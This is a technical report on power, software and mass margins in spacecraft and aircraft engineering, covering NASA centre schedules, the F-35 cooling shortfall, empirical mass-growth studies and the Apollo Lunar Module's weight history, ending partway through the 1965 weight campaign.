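JPL requires a 15 percent power margin at this review, in every mode that the mission depends on. The spacecraft falls short in safe mode, even though it uses the least power then. Its panels may not face the Sun squarely in an emergency, and its heaters have to warm instruments that no longer produce their own heat. Saving 8 W of heating would raise the margin to 15 percent.

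The end-of-life figures matter as much as those at the start of the mission. If the panels deliver 1,000 W when new, the margin while sending data is about 50 percent at the start but 16 percent at the end. A team that checked only the starting margin might add an instrument that the spacecraft could not run in its last year.

### The schedules at Goddard and JPL

Goddard Space Flight Center sets its power margins by project phase and measures them against the supply at the end of the mission:

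margin (%) = 100 × (available power − estimated power) / available power

With a margin of 25 percent by this formula, the load can grow by 33 percent before it uses everything. The two centres' requirements compare as follows:

| | Before Phase A (early concepts) | Phase A (concept and requirements) | Phase B (preliminary design) | Phase C (final design and building) | Phase D (assembly, test and launch) |
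|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, % of available power | over 25 | over 20 | over 15 | over 10 | over 5 |
| Goddard, as % of estimated load | 33 | 25 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| JPL, % of basic load | none set | 25 | 15 | 12, then 10 | 10 |

Goddard's figures apply at the end of each phase, while JPL's apply at the nearest milestones. JPL's figure is 12 percent at the critical design review and 10 percent from the system integration review onwards.

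JPL's margin comes on top of the growth allowance. Goddard is less clear. Its general rule adds the mission's margin to expected growth, but its power formula uses only "estimated" power and defines no growth allowance. In the example, if the estimate is the basic load plus losses, safe mode has a Goddard margin of 20 percent, which passes the requirement for the end of Phase B. If the estimate also includes both allowances, the margin is under 10 percent and fails.

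JPL notes that the AIAA's power standard, S-122, divides by the predicted load instead. JPL says it departs from the standard so that its power formula matches the one for mass. The margin in safe mode would be 10.6 percent under the S-122 formula.

### Energy and batteries

A spacecraft can briefly use more power than its panels supply if a battery covers the difference. Engineers then have to budget energy too, which is power multiplied by time. JPL applies the same percentages to energy margins as to power margins, but warns that an adequate total over a whole orbit can hide a short period when the battery runs too low. Its example is Europa Clipper, whose long, quiet orbits include short bursts of activity as the spacecraft flies past Jupiter's moon Europa.

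Suppose a spacecraft's panels supply 600 W on a ten-day orbit. The spacecraft uses 450 W most of the time, but 900 W during a two-hour flyby. Over the whole orbit, the panels supply about 32 percent more energy than the spacecraft needs. But during the flyby, the battery has to provide the other 300 W for two hours, or 600 watt-hours. A full 2,000 watt-hour battery would drop to 70 percent charge.

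JPL therefore sets a separate margin for the battery's lowest charge. The charge must stay at least 10 percentage points above the permitted minimum until engineers have measured the loads and their durations and tested the battery, and at least 5 points above it afterwards. If the permitted minimum in this example were 62 percent, the 8-point margin would be enough only after the measurements and the battery test.

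### What makes power different from mass

A power shortage need not end a mission, because operators can turn equipment off. They can run two instruments in turn instead of together, or wait to send data until the heaters need less power, though they lose some observations by doing so. In safe mode they have little left to turn off. Goddard therefore expects every spacecraft to have an emergency mode in which it uses the minimum of hardware and still generates more power than it consumes. JPL says a spacecraft should be able to stay safe without commands from the ground for at least ten days after separating from its rocket, in case the ground equipment fails or the engineers need time to work out a problem.

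Supplying more power usually adds mass, in larger panels, bigger batteries or heavier cables. A team that is short of power can use up its mass margin fixing the shortage, so the two budgets need to be checked together. A spacecraft can also run out of electrical connections. JPL requires 30 percent spare power switches and circuits when the final design begins, so that engineers can add a late item, such as another heater, without redesigning the power system. JPL exempts the power used by electric engines from its standard percentages, since spacecraft with these engines can trade power against mass and thrusting time.

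A spacecraft no longer needs mass margin at launch, because almost nothing will add weight afterwards. Power demand and supply can both still change, and Goddard says its final power margin of 5 percent is partly to cover uncertainties in flight, while JPL holds 10 percent.

### Room for software to grow

Engineers also keep room in a spacecraft's computer, for much the same reasons. Goddard's formula for flight software subtracts the resource in use from the amount allocated to the software and divides the result by the allocation. A margin of 50 percent therefore lets usage double. Its current levels are:

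| Resource | Requirements review | Preliminary design review | Critical design review | Shipping or flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How engineers know the usage | Estimate | Analysis | Analysis or measurement | Measurement |
| Average processor use | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Deadlines | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Permanent memory, fixed in flight | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Permanent memory, rewritable in flight | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
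| Working memory | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Data connections | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

A deadline is the time within which the processor must respond. If the deadline is 50 milliseconds and the processor needs 20, the margin is 60 percent.

Goddard tells teams to choose a column of the table mainly by how they know the usage (the first row), and only secondarily by the project's phase (the column headings). A team that reuses old code and has measured most of it could fill 80 percent of its fixed memory by the preliminary design review without causing concern. A project with little existing code and many open questions may still need the margins of the requirements review at its critical design review, according to *Resource Margins*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook.

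The last column separates the room needed for development from the room needed afterwards. Engineers cannot change fixed memory after launch, so they can fill it completely. For rewritable memory, Goddard wants to keep 30 percent free, because most missions outlast their planned lifetime and eventually need new software to fix a fault or add a capability. Neither threshold is a hard limit, and crossing one is meant to start a discussion.

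Other NASA centres start with larger margins and finish with smaller ones. JPL requires a 75 percent margin when the team chooses the computer, which lets the software grow to four times its estimated size, then 60 percent at the preliminary design review and 20 percent at launch. NASA attributes the high early figures to JPL's experience with unprecedented spacecraft, whose software often ended up having to do much more than planned. Because the margin is set before the team buys the computer, the team also has to consider expected growth when choosing one. Marshall Space Flight Center sets separate margins for each resource, but only from the critical design review, when changing the processor would probably be expensive.

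### The F-35's cooling problem

Aircraft stay in service for decades, and their owners keep adding equipment. On the F-35, a US fighter that the military expects to fly into the 2070s, demand quickly outgrew the spare capacity its designers left. Its power and thermal management system removes heat from the radar, computers and other electronics, and runs on bleed air, which is compressed air taken from the engine.

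The original specification for the F135 engine allocated 15 kW of bleed air extraction to cooling. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, then in charge of the programme, told Congress that the maker had designed and tested the engine to this figure with some margin for growth (*Statement of Lieutenant General Eric Fick*, 2022). The aircraft needed more air than planned late in its initial development and early in Block 4, a large package of new weapons, sensors and software. To supply the extra air, the engine has to run hotter, which wears it out sooner.

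By 2023, the programme office was describing the air and power taken from the engine as "nearly double the specification value", according to Defense Daily. The National Interest's *Heat Problems Could Stop the F-35 Fighter Cold* compares about 15 kW of expected heat with around 30 kW today, and Janes reports that the current cooling system can handle at most 30 kW. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some describe air taken from the engine and others describe heat removed or cooling capacity, but they all suggest that demand has roughly doubled.

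Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, discovered the mismatch long before most of the aircraft were built. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the company found in 2008 that the cooling system would need more air than planned, and asked for a change to the engine in 2013. Programme officials decided it was too late to redesign the engine and accepted more wear, more maintenance and a shorter engine life.

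The first part of the shortfall arose because two suppliers worked to different numbers, so it was not really growth in service. Honeywell, which makes the cooling system, says in *PTMS Myth Busting* that it met Lockheed Martin's requirements, while Pratt & Whitney built the engine to a different bleed air requirement set by the government. Honeywell has an interest in this version, and programme officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin had defined the engine's air supply. Both accounts agree that the engine met its specification. In 2023 the head of the programme office accepted that the specification was wrong, telling Congress that "we did under-spec the engine", as quoted in The War Zone's *F-35 Engine Running Too Hot Due To Under-Speccing, Upgrade Now Vital*.

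To find this error, somebody had to compare the air the cooling system would take with the air the engine could supply. A margin inside the engine's own budget could not have exposed it. Engineers make this kind of comparison routinely when they budget mass, because every subsystem's allocation comes out of one total.

Block 4 then added real growth in demand. According to GAO, Lockheed Martin did not expect to need more cooling when it proposed the package. The new equipment does need more. In mass budgeting, this would be called out-of-scope growth, because the customer changed what the aircraft had to do.

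### What the extra demand costs

An overworked engine keeps running but needs repairs sooner. GAO reports that the programme added $38 billion to its estimate of lifetime costs because of the cooling problem, mostly for engine wear. That is about $15 million for each of the 2,470 aircraft the US military plans to buy. The engine's original specified life was 2,000 hours for two versions of the aircraft and 1,500 for the F-35B, which can land vertically.

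The engine can meet further demand, but it will wear even faster. The cooling system has a firmer limit, and Fick warned in 2022 that it was already using nearly as much air as it could. Officials told GAO that the present engine could support the equipment planned up to 2035, although the engine's life would be much shorter, but that the aircraft would need a better cooling system to carry all of that equipment.

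Block 4 also makes the aircraft heavier, which is a particular problem for the F-35B, whose designers had already faced a weight crisis in 2004. GAO reports that the added weight reduces the F-35B's vertical lift, and that officials saw upgrading the existing engine as the only workable remedy. An alternative engine under development for the US Air Force offered better performance but did not fit the F-35B. All but one of the combinations of engine and cooling system that the programme compared would add weight, the exception being the simplest cooling upgrade with the engine unchanged.

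### The planned upgrades

The programme chose to upgrade the core of the existing engine, which should restore the engine's original life. In September 2025, GAO reported that Pratt & Whitney had a $1.3 billion contract to reduce the risks of the new design before full development. Two technologies for making its turbine blades were still immature, and production was due to start in 2031, 23 years after Lockheed Martin found the shortfall.

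In July 2026, plans for the engine upgrade included ground tests in late 2027 and flight tests around 2030 (Wolfe, 2026, *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Set For Key Design Review Next Month*). By mid-September, Pratt & Whitney had completed a risk reduction design review (Satam, 2026, *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Completes Risk Reduction Design Review*).

The cooling upgrade is at an earlier stage. Lockheed Martin received $107 million in December 2024 for a two-year study of the options, and a decision is due in December 2026. GAO noted that production would begin in 2033, the year the equipment planned for after Block 4 will need the extra cooling. The schedule therefore leaves little or no time for delays. In its 2023 audit, GAO reported that the programme needed the new cooling system by 2029.

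The study also has to determine how much room for growth to leave this time. *F-35 Program And Lockheed Martin To Finish F-35 PTMS Analysis Soon* (Wolfe, 2026) gives the range under consideration as 62 to 80 kW. If 15 kW was the right starting point, the designers would have had to leave 76 percent of the capacity unused, by Goddard's formula, to allow for growth to 62 kW, and 81 percent to allow for 80 kW. Goddard's largest power margin is 25 percent, and only JPL's early software margin comes close to the percentages needed here. An engine with that much spare air would have been larger or heavier from the start, and in 2001 nobody could have known that the aircraft would need it.

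The choice between the two ends of the range also determines the margin. A system built for 80 kW would have 22.5 percent of its capacity to spare if demand settled at 62 kW. But Janes reports forecasts that demand will reach 80 kW, in which case the larger system would have no margin and the smaller one would be 18 kW short. A committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted by Wolfe, argues that "maximizing capability growth margin for future cooling demands is critical". The aircraft would still have about four decades of service left when the new system entered production.

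## How much do spacecraft really grow, and are the allowances large enough?

NASA's science satellites have typically gained about 40 percent in mass between the start of preliminary design and launch. Engineers have usually reserved about 30 percent for growth, counting allowance and margin together, so most of these satellites started with too little reserve. The main US standard's levels for later reviews better match the growth still to come, but a satellite that starts with too little reserve will usually still have too little at those reviews.

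### Ten NASA missions

Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008), in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, compared the early designs of ten NASA missions with the spacecraft that flew between 2000 and 2007. They took each satellite's basic mass and power at the start of Phase B, when preliminary design begins, and again at the two design reviews and at launch. Average growth since the start of Phase B was:

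| | PDR | CDR | Launch | Standard deviation at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (%) | 19 | 31 | 43 | 19 |
| Power (%) | 17 | 31 | 42 | 38 |

With only ten missions, even the averages are uncertain. Freaner and colleagues estimate with 90 percent confidence that the true average mass growth is between 33 and 53 percent, and the range for power growth is twice as wide.

If growth follows a bell curve with these averages and spreads, about three in four missions gain more than 30 percent in mass, and about three in five need over 30 percent more power. To cover four missions in five, a project would need allowances of about 59 percent for mass and 74 percent for power. With average growth, the satellite budgeted earlier, which started at 760 kg and had a limit of 1,000 kg, would end up about 87 kg over that limit.

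Freaner and colleagues calculate the customary 30 percent allowance from the basic mass. If it were calculated from the allowable mass instead, it would leave room for 43 percent growth. That equals the average growth they found, so about half of all missions would still exceed it.

Some current rules allow for more growth than the old guideline. A project with a 16 percent growth allowance has 39 percent in all under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's early margin of 23 percent, and 31 percent under Goddard's minimum margin of 15 percent. The European Space Agency's 44 percent for an entirely new spacecraft would just cover average growth, but the agency requires less when a spacecraft reuses existing equipment.

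### Growth by subsystem

The averages for whole satellites conceal large differences between their parts. Freaner and colleagues give these ranges for the ten missions, from the start of Phase B to launch:

| Subsystem | Lowest (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 33 | 67 | 155 |
| Structure and mechanisms | 7 | 60 | 142 |
| Thermal control | −11 | 60 | 220 |
| Power supply | −9 | 53 | 103 |
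| Attitude control | −14 | 23 | 58 |
| Propulsion | −69 | 17 | 69 |
| Onboard computer and data handling | −37 | 6 | 100 |
| Communications | −43 | 6 | 76 |

Only the instruments and the structure grew on every mission. The structure carries everything else, so it probably gained mass partly because other parts did. Radios and computers hardly grew on average, but one mission's computer system doubled in mass and another's lost more than a third. A flat 30 percent allowance would have exceeded the average radio's growth but covered only half of the average structure's.

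Measured growth can be much larger when the comparison starts from an earlier design. A team of scientists published a concept for STEREO, a pair of satellites that observe eruptions from the Sun, in November 1997. By launch in 2006, the dry spacecraft had grown from 134 to 421 kg, its instruments from 69 to 149 kg, and its average power from 152 to 503 W. It also stored eight times as much data and needed a bigger rocket, a Delta II instead of a Taurus. The extra data storage suggests that the scientists wanted more from the mission than they had in 1997, and a growth allowance does not cover such changes.

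### Later NASA studies

*Optimism in early conceptual designs* (Bitten, Freaner and Emmons, 2010) extended the work to twenty missions. *Instrument Schedule Delays*, by Bitten and Mahr, reports that in this larger set the instruments grew in mass by 60 percent on average and the spacecraft carrying them by 33 percent. If instruments make up a quarter of a satellite's mass, total growth is about 40 percent, close to the earlier result. The twenty missions include all ten from the earlier work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

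Bitten and Mahr infer that instruments are less mature than spacecraft when a project starts. Science missions need new instruments, while industry has built many similar spacecraft. They propose starting work on the instruments first to reduce uncertainty before the spacecraft's design is fixed. Their evidence for this concerns cost and delays more than mass.

*Life Cycle Cost Growth Study* (Freaner, 2011) reports a much higher figure, that the instruments on the twenty missions gained 77 percent in mass between the preliminary design review and launch. This is probably a mistake, because the presentation also gives 77 percent for the instruments' cost growth over that period, and Bitten and Mahr report 60 percent mass growth over a longer period.

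Plumer and Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, used NASA's project records to follow 46 sets of instrument data through the main reviews. Their percentages show how much mass an instrument still had to gain before launch, relative to its mass at each review:

| Growth still to come (%) | Concept study or requirements review | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −64 | −88 | −19 |
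| A quarter grew less than | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Median | 39 | 12 | 3 |
| Average | 38 | 14 | 6 |
| A quarter grew more than | 59 | 27 | 11 |
| Highest | 185 | 118 | 33 |

The spread narrows almost as sharply as the average falls. At the requirements review, an engineer who knew only the average could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction. By the critical design review, half of the instruments were 0 to 11 percent from their final mass.

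To estimate growth between reviews, Plumer and Elliott fitted an exponential curve:

average growth still to come = 40.5% × e^(−2.187 × maturity)

Maturity runs from 0 at the start to 0.6 at the preliminary design review, 0.8 at the critical design review and 1 at launch. The curve gives 11 percent at the preliminary review and 7 percent at the critical one, near the measured averages of 14 and 6. Because an exponential curve never reaches zero, it still gives 4.5 percent at launch, when no growth remains.

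MacKenzie and Burgess summarise further NASA studies from 2012 to 2014, in which instruments grew by an average of 30 to 40 percent between the requirements review and launch, and spacecraft by 30 to 50 percent. The 2006 edition of S-120 sets a figure of 27 percent at that review.

### Spy satellites and the trouble with heritage

The NASA studies draw on overlapping projects, so MacKenzie and Burgess's study for the US spy satellite agency is a useful independent check. They gathered 21 contracts from that agency and the Department of Defense, dating from 1980 onwards, and compared each unit's mass at contract award with its final mass. Six contracts came from new competitions, eleven went to a contractor without competition and four were for demonstrations.

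The contracts listed 1,218 units, but MacKenzie and Burgess excluded 550 of them. The largest group, 245 units, appeared in only the first design or only the last. Another 68 changed in number per satellite. Most of the rest had doubtful matches or unreliable information about how much of the design was new. Excluding these units helps to show how an individual unit grows, but it leaves out units that designers forgot or dropped. A whole satellite may therefore grow by much more or less than the units left in the sample.

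The share of new design had the strongest influence on growth, but units that contractors planned to reuse unchanged often grew too. Contractors eventually modified most of the 181 units listed as "0% new", and most of those got heavier. No more than about a fifth lost mass. The ISO draft allows only 1 to 5 percent for existing hardware, and the US Air Force's rules roughly halve the required margin for satellites that are mostly heritage, both on the assumption that the hardware will stay as planned.

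NASA has had similar trouble. For the *SMD Cost/Schedule Performance Study*, Perry (2010) interviewed the teams behind the agency's science projects, and eight blamed poor early planning for significant problems. Their complaints included underestimates, inexperience and expected heritage that did not materialise.

For entirely new units, growth exceeded the 2006 S-120 allowances in most categories. The allowances below are for hardware whose mass engineers have only estimated:

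| Growth in % of basic mass | New competitions | Demonstrations | Follow-on contracts | S-120 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics under 5 kg | 69 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 43 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 36 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Structures and mechanisms | 89 | 51 | 46 | 25 |
| Thermal control | 75 | 51 | 29 | 25 |
| Batteries | 82 | 47 | 43 | 25 |
| Solar arrays | 82 | 47 | 43 | 30 |
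| Wiring harness | 82 | 47 | 43 | 60 |
| Propulsion | 73 | 43 | 38 | 25 |

Batteries, solar arrays and harnesses have identical growth figures, probably because the statistical model treats them as one kind of hardware. The harness is the only item for which the standard's allowance was clearly generous, except in new competitions.

This comparison understates what the standard covers, because the allowance is meant to cover only part of the growth. Margin covers some of the rest, and S-120 adds about 15 percent for it at contract award. With those 15 points added to each allowance, the standard covers average growth in seven of the nine categories for follow-on contracts and four of nine for demonstrations. It covers none for new competitions, although it misses by only one point for large electronics. MacKenzie and Burgess also conclude that the extra 15 percent is too small for the worst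 cases.

Spacecraft designed for new competitions grow much more than those built as follow-on work, even with the same amount of new design. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that contractors on follow-on work know the hardware better and have less reason to submit a "buy-in" design, an optimistic one intended to win the contract. Freaner also blames over-optimism, saying that people who propose NASA missions are in "marketing mode".

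If optimism causes much of the growth, larger allowances may not help for long, because a bidder can offset a higher percentage by submitting a lower basic mass. Similarly, Freaner expects that if NASA raised its cost reserves, costs would probably soon outgrow them.

### When satellites gain the mass

A depletion schedule can start too low, fall too fast or both. To compare only the rates of decline, MacKenzie and Burgess set each schedule's starting value to 100 percent. Their own curve comes from separate data on 15 spy and Air Force satellite programmes. Based on the averages above for the ten NASA missions, 24 of the 43 points of growth came after the preliminary design review, including 12 after the critical design review.

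| Share of growth still to come (%) | Start | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten NASA missions, from the start of Phase B | 100 | 56 | 28 |
| Spy and Air Force satellites, from contract award | 100 | 48 | 25 |
| S-120 schedule, from contract award | 100 | 70 | 40 |

Satellites thus gain mass earlier than the standard assumes, and its schedule keeps a larger share in reserve than they have needed. The standard is even more cautious when measured in kilograms, because its percentages apply to a basic mass that grows from one review to the next. A satellite that exactly met those percentages would have 75 percent of its original room for growth left at the preliminary design review and 46 percent at the critical design review.

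The rows have different starting points. NASA's Phase B starts near the requirements review, by which time the spy and Air Force satellites had already gained 22 percent of their total growth. Of their growth after that review, 62 percent was still to come at the preliminary design review and 32 percent at the critical design review. On the same basis, the S-120 figures are 78 and 44 percent, so the gap between the standard and the satellites remains.

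A low start and a slow decline partly cancel out. On average, a NASA satellite that started Phase B at 100 kg reached 119 kg at the preliminary design review and 143 kg at launch, so it still had 24 kg to gain, or 20 percent of its mass at the review. This is how the remaining growth compares with the allowance and margin in S-120:

| % of basic mass at each milestone | Start of Phase B | PDR | CDR |
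|---|---|---|---|
| Growth still to come, ten NASA missions | 43 | 20 | 9 |
| Growth still to come, NASA instruments | 38 | 14 | 6 |
| S-120 allowance plus margin | 27 | 21 | 12 |

The comparison is approximate because it divides one average by another. It suggests that the standard's allowance is far too small at the start, about enough for an average satellite at the preliminary design review, and slightly more than enough at the critical design review.

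But a satellite that began with too little room for growth would rarely have that much left. Suppose the 100 kg satellite has an allowable mass of 130 kg. At 119 kg it has 11 kg left, or about 9 percent, which is below the standard's 21 percent. This would be red in the Air Force's table. A project can learn of the shortage from the later levels, but by then it has to remove mass, find a bigger rocket or cut back the mission.

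### Are the comparisons fair?

MacKenzie and Burgess note that their totals include requirements the customer refined or added after the award, so the totals are not directly comparable with the growth allowance. They consider the allowable mass the closest equivalent, although it also excludes added requirements. None of these studies separates in-scope from out-of-scope growth, so customer changes may account for some of the apparent shortfall.

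Other features of the data make growth look smaller than it was. The NASA studies cover only missions that reached launch, and in the experience of Karpati and colleagues, cancelled satellites are almost always too heavy. Three of the ten missions also dropped equipment during development: Dawn lost two instruments, CloudSat one, and Earth Observing-1 three experimental technologies. Without these cuts, their mass would presumably have grown more.

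Growth also depends on how close a project is to its mass limit. A team near the limit pays for lighter parts, while one with mass to spare may accept heavier, cheaper ones. A project might therefore have grown more with a larger allowance. Records of past growth can't show how much mass a design would have gained without efforts to limit it.

A 2010 study by Thompson and colleagues, quoted in *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (Charoenboonvivat, 2025), found that 30 percent of historical programmes outgrew a recommended 32.5 percent for allowance and margin. The bell curve for the ten NASA missions puts that share much higher, at about 70 percent. The 2010 study covered space vehicles for exploration as well as other programmes, and may have measured growth from a different point. The two results differ too much to treat 43 percent as a constant for all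 spacecraft.

NASA and the US spy satellite agency used separate data and different methods, and both found that average growth exceeded most of the published allowances. How far it exceeded them is less certain, and there is much less evidence about in-scope growth alone.

### Mass growth and cost

Heavier satellites usually cost more, and cost estimators use mass to predict cost. Freaner and colleagues give STEREO as an example. The project estimated a cost of $299 million, including a 20 percent reserve, but the final cost was $551 million. When estimators applied their usual methods to the final design instead of the 1997 concept, they predicted the cost accurately, so the error came from the early design inputs rather than the methods.

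Missions with more mass growth do not generally have more cost growth. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, a digest of earlier cost studies, lists a finding of "little-to-no correlation" between the two across 30 NASA science missions and more than 100 individual instruments. The National Academies trace the finding to a 2009 NASA study by Mlynczak and Perry.

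Timing may be part of the explanation. On the ten missions, nearly three quarters of the mass growth came before the critical design review. In the projects Perry studied, cost growth from causes within the project averaged 4 percent up to that review but 24 percent by launch. Much of the late cost growth comes from problems that add little mass, such as an instrument that arrives months late while the rest of the team waits. Saving mass also costs money, so a project may keep its mass under control by overspending.

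A mass allowance is therefore poor protection against cost overruns, and the evidence for cost reserves is also weak. Across 24 projects, Perry found no correlation between the size of the planned cost reserve and how well the project kept to its budget. This does not prove that reserves are useless, because managers may give the largest ones to the projects they expect to have the most trouble.

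### Allowances based on probability

A fixed percentage shows how much growth engineers expect, but not how likely the vehicle is to exceed it. Engineers can instead assign probabilities to different amounts of growth, then reserve enough mass to keep the risk of exceeding the limit acceptable. For the ten NASA missions, a project that accepted a one-in-five risk would reserve 59 percent, while one that accepted a one-in-two risk would reserve 43 percent.

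Freaner and colleagues suggest a triangular distribution for the structure's growth, with a lower limit of 21 percent, a middle value of 60 percent and an upper limit of 142 percent. The middle value is the average from their data. If an engineer makes it the peak of the triangle, the distribution's average is 74 percent, 14 points higher than the data's, because the upper limit is much further from the peak than the lower limit is.

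Freaner and colleagues also tried wider ranges in a cost estimate for STEREO, based on its design at the requirements review. With the customary range for mass, from 10 percent below the estimate to 30 percent above, the model gave a 19 percent chance that the mission would cost at least as much as it eventually did. With the ranges from the ten missions, the chance rose to 42 percent. But STEREO is one of the ten, so its own growth helped set the ranges, and they do not regard the example as conclusive.

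Charoenboonvivat, in a NASA memorandum from August 2025, applies probabilities to a nuclear reactor that would supply 40 kW of electricity on the Moon or Mars. NASA's sizing tool adds a fixed 20 percent for growth. The memorandum replaces this with a score for each subsystem, based on two ratings from 1 to 9 for each of its components. One rates how ready the technology is, and the other how difficult it will be to develop further:

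score = sum of (9 − readiness + difficulty) / (18 × number of components)

A component with a readiness of 5 and a difficulty of 3, for example, scores (4 + 3) / 18 = 0.39. Charoenboonvivat uses the score as the average growth, here 39 percent, and puts a beta distribution around it, a flexible curve that in this case runs from 0 to 100 percent growth. A computer draws a growth figure at random for every subsystem, adds up the masses and repeats this 10,000 times. For one version of the reactor, the results were:

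| Subsystem | With fixed 20% (kg) | Average growth from the score (%) | New estimate (kg, ± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 1,696 | 36 | 1,922 ± 126 |
| Shield | 1,800 | 36 | 2,041 ± 137 |
| Power conversion | 1,418 | 56 | 1,839 ± 135 |
| Heat rejection | 1,061 | 24 | 1,091 ± 57 |
| Power management | 481 | 43 | 573 ± 40 |
| Utility interface | 1,046 | 56 | 1,356 ± 98 |
| Total | 7,502 | 41 | 8,825 ± 262 |

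The new total is 1,323 kg higher. The average growth of 41 percent is close to what Freaner and colleagues measured, but this is a coincidence because Charoenboonvivat did not derive the scores from records of mass growth. The memorandum assumes that a readiness score can be used as a growth percentage and calls its framework preliminary. If every score were 0.1 too low, the reactor would gain about another 620 kg.

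The spread of 262 kg is probably much too narrow. It is about 4 percent of the reactor's basic mass, while growth on the ten NASA missions had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One reason is that the method treats the subsystems as independent, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. But according to the memorandum, a change in the power conversion system can also require a bigger radiator. If all the subsystems grew together, the spread would be 593 kg, the sum of their individual spreads.

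The spread also depends on a setting that Charoenboonvivat chose by judgement. Other values of that setting gave spreads of 82 kg or 540 kg, with almost the same average. The curves also exclude outcomes that have occurred, such as 220 percent growth in thermal control on one of the ten missions and a 69 percent reduction in propulsion on another. The memorandum says its example probabilities are not for use in decisions, and suggests shaping the curves with records of how similar hardware has grown.

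### A shared record of growth

Such records have been scarce. According to Freaner and colleagues, teams often lost or discarded their data after launch before NASA began collecting technical and cost data at project milestones in the mid-2000s. Even NASA's collection had complete data for only ten missions when they did their study.

In 2020, NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical problems across the agency, recommended maintaining and expanding a shared database of mass growth. The centre had started the database with data from the Apollo programme, the Space Launch System rocket and two planetary missions, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and Juno, and expected to be able to add about 40 more spacecraft.

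The database records basic, predicted and allowable mass every month or quarter and, where available, how much of the hardware has reached each level of maturity. With these figures, engineers could compare a project's later growth with the allowance it held, rather than with a published guideline. They could also see whether the predicted mass stayed level, as it should if the allowance was right. Separating the contractor's growth from the customer's would also require recording which changes came from new requirements.

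## Why did some programmes outgrow their allowances, and what did they do?

The Apollo Lunar Module and the F-35B fighter both became too heavy for their jobs partway through development. Their engineers had expected some growth but allowed too little for it, and neither programme made an all-out effort to cut weight until the design was well advanced. Both recovered by making many small weight savings and relaxing requirements, and a more powerful rocket also helped the lander. Apollo's service module flew on the same rocket but hardly grew in the same years, so comparing it with the lander helps test the usual explanations for overruns.

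### The Apollo Lunar Module

The Lunar Module carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface and back. In November 1962, Grumman won the contract to build it. The Saturn V rocket had to launch the lander together with the command module, which housed the crew, and the service module, which held the command module's main engine. NASA gave each of the three craft a "control weight", which corresponds to the allowable mass.

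Extra weight was a particular problem on the lander. Thomas Kelly, Grumman's chief engineer for the lander, explains in an interview (Kelly 2000, *Oral History Transcript*) that every pound taken down to the surface and back to orbit required over three more pounds of propellant. That is a growth factor of about four, close to the average for passenger aircraft.

In December 1962 the lander's estimated weight was 9,752 kg and its limit was 11,567 kg, according to *Spacecraft weights by Quarter*, an appendix to NASA's chronology of Apollo. NASA also set a target 454 kg below the limit. Meeting the targets would have left room for more fuel and a more flexible mission, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *LM Weight*.

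The lander's weight could therefore grow by 18.6 percent before it reached its limit. That room for growth would rate red at go-ahead in the US Air Force's current table, though the comparison is rough because the lander's weight included propellant.

The appendix covers the period up to September 1964, and *The Apollo Spacecraft*, another part of the chronology, continues the record to the end of 1965. Converted from pounds, some of the entries are:

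| | Limit (kg) | Estimate (kg) | Room left (kg) | Room left (% of estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 11,567 | 9,752 | 1,815 | 18.6 |
| June 1963 | 11,961 | 11,521 | 440 | 3.8 |
| December 1963 | 12,111 | 13,819 | −1,708 | −12.4 |
| March 1964 | 13,381 | 12,315 | 1,066 | 8.7 |
| September 1964 | 13,381 | 13,350 | 31 | 0.2 |
| March 1965 | 13,381 | 13,768 | −387 | −2.8 |
| June 1965 | 13,381 | 13,972 | −591 | −4.2 |
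| September 1965 | 14,515 | 14,420 | 95 | 0.7 |
| December 1965 | 14,606 | 14,333 | 273 | 1.9 |

The lander used up its original room for growth in less than a year. NASA could raise the limit because the Saturn V was improving. In spring 1963, according to *Lunar Module*, the rocket's designers were discussing an increase in its lifting capacity from 40,800 to 44,200 kg. That would allow a lander of 12,700 to 13,600 kg, compared with 9,000 kg in Grumman's proposal.

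A higher limit can make a weight problem seem to disappear. In March 1964, Joseph Gavin, Grumman's programme director for the lunar lander, told the press, "We're fighting to keep down weight but we're within our budget" (Erickson, 2020, *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program*). This was true, but only because NASA had raised the limit by 1,270 kg since December. Under the old limit, the lander would still have been about 200 kg too heavy.

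Kelly attributes most of the early growth to extra redundancy, which made the lander more reliable, and to a better understanding of the mission. For example, NASA decided that it had overestimated how much weight the Moon's surface could bear, so Grumman enlarged the foot pads from 22 to 91 cm across. The legs then had to fold to fit inside the rocket. Later, NASA inspected a full-size mock-up and approved changes that could add between 68 and 453 kg.

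### The campaign of 1965

NASA approved another increase in the limit in May 1965, but in June one of its managers warned that the lander would probably outgrow the new limit too. In August an engineer wrote that the lander might become too heavy to do its job. By September, according to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, the head of systems engineering was reporting that spacecraft weight had outgrown predictions "by a serious margin". Kelly recalled that the Saturn V "just couldn't take any more" weight.

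Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft for NASA, then set up a Weight Control Board, which heard proposals from the subsystem managers every week. Shea also appointed three task forces. One looked for ways to make the hardware lighter, another for requirements NASA could reduce, and the third for weight savings in how the crew would operate the spacecraft.

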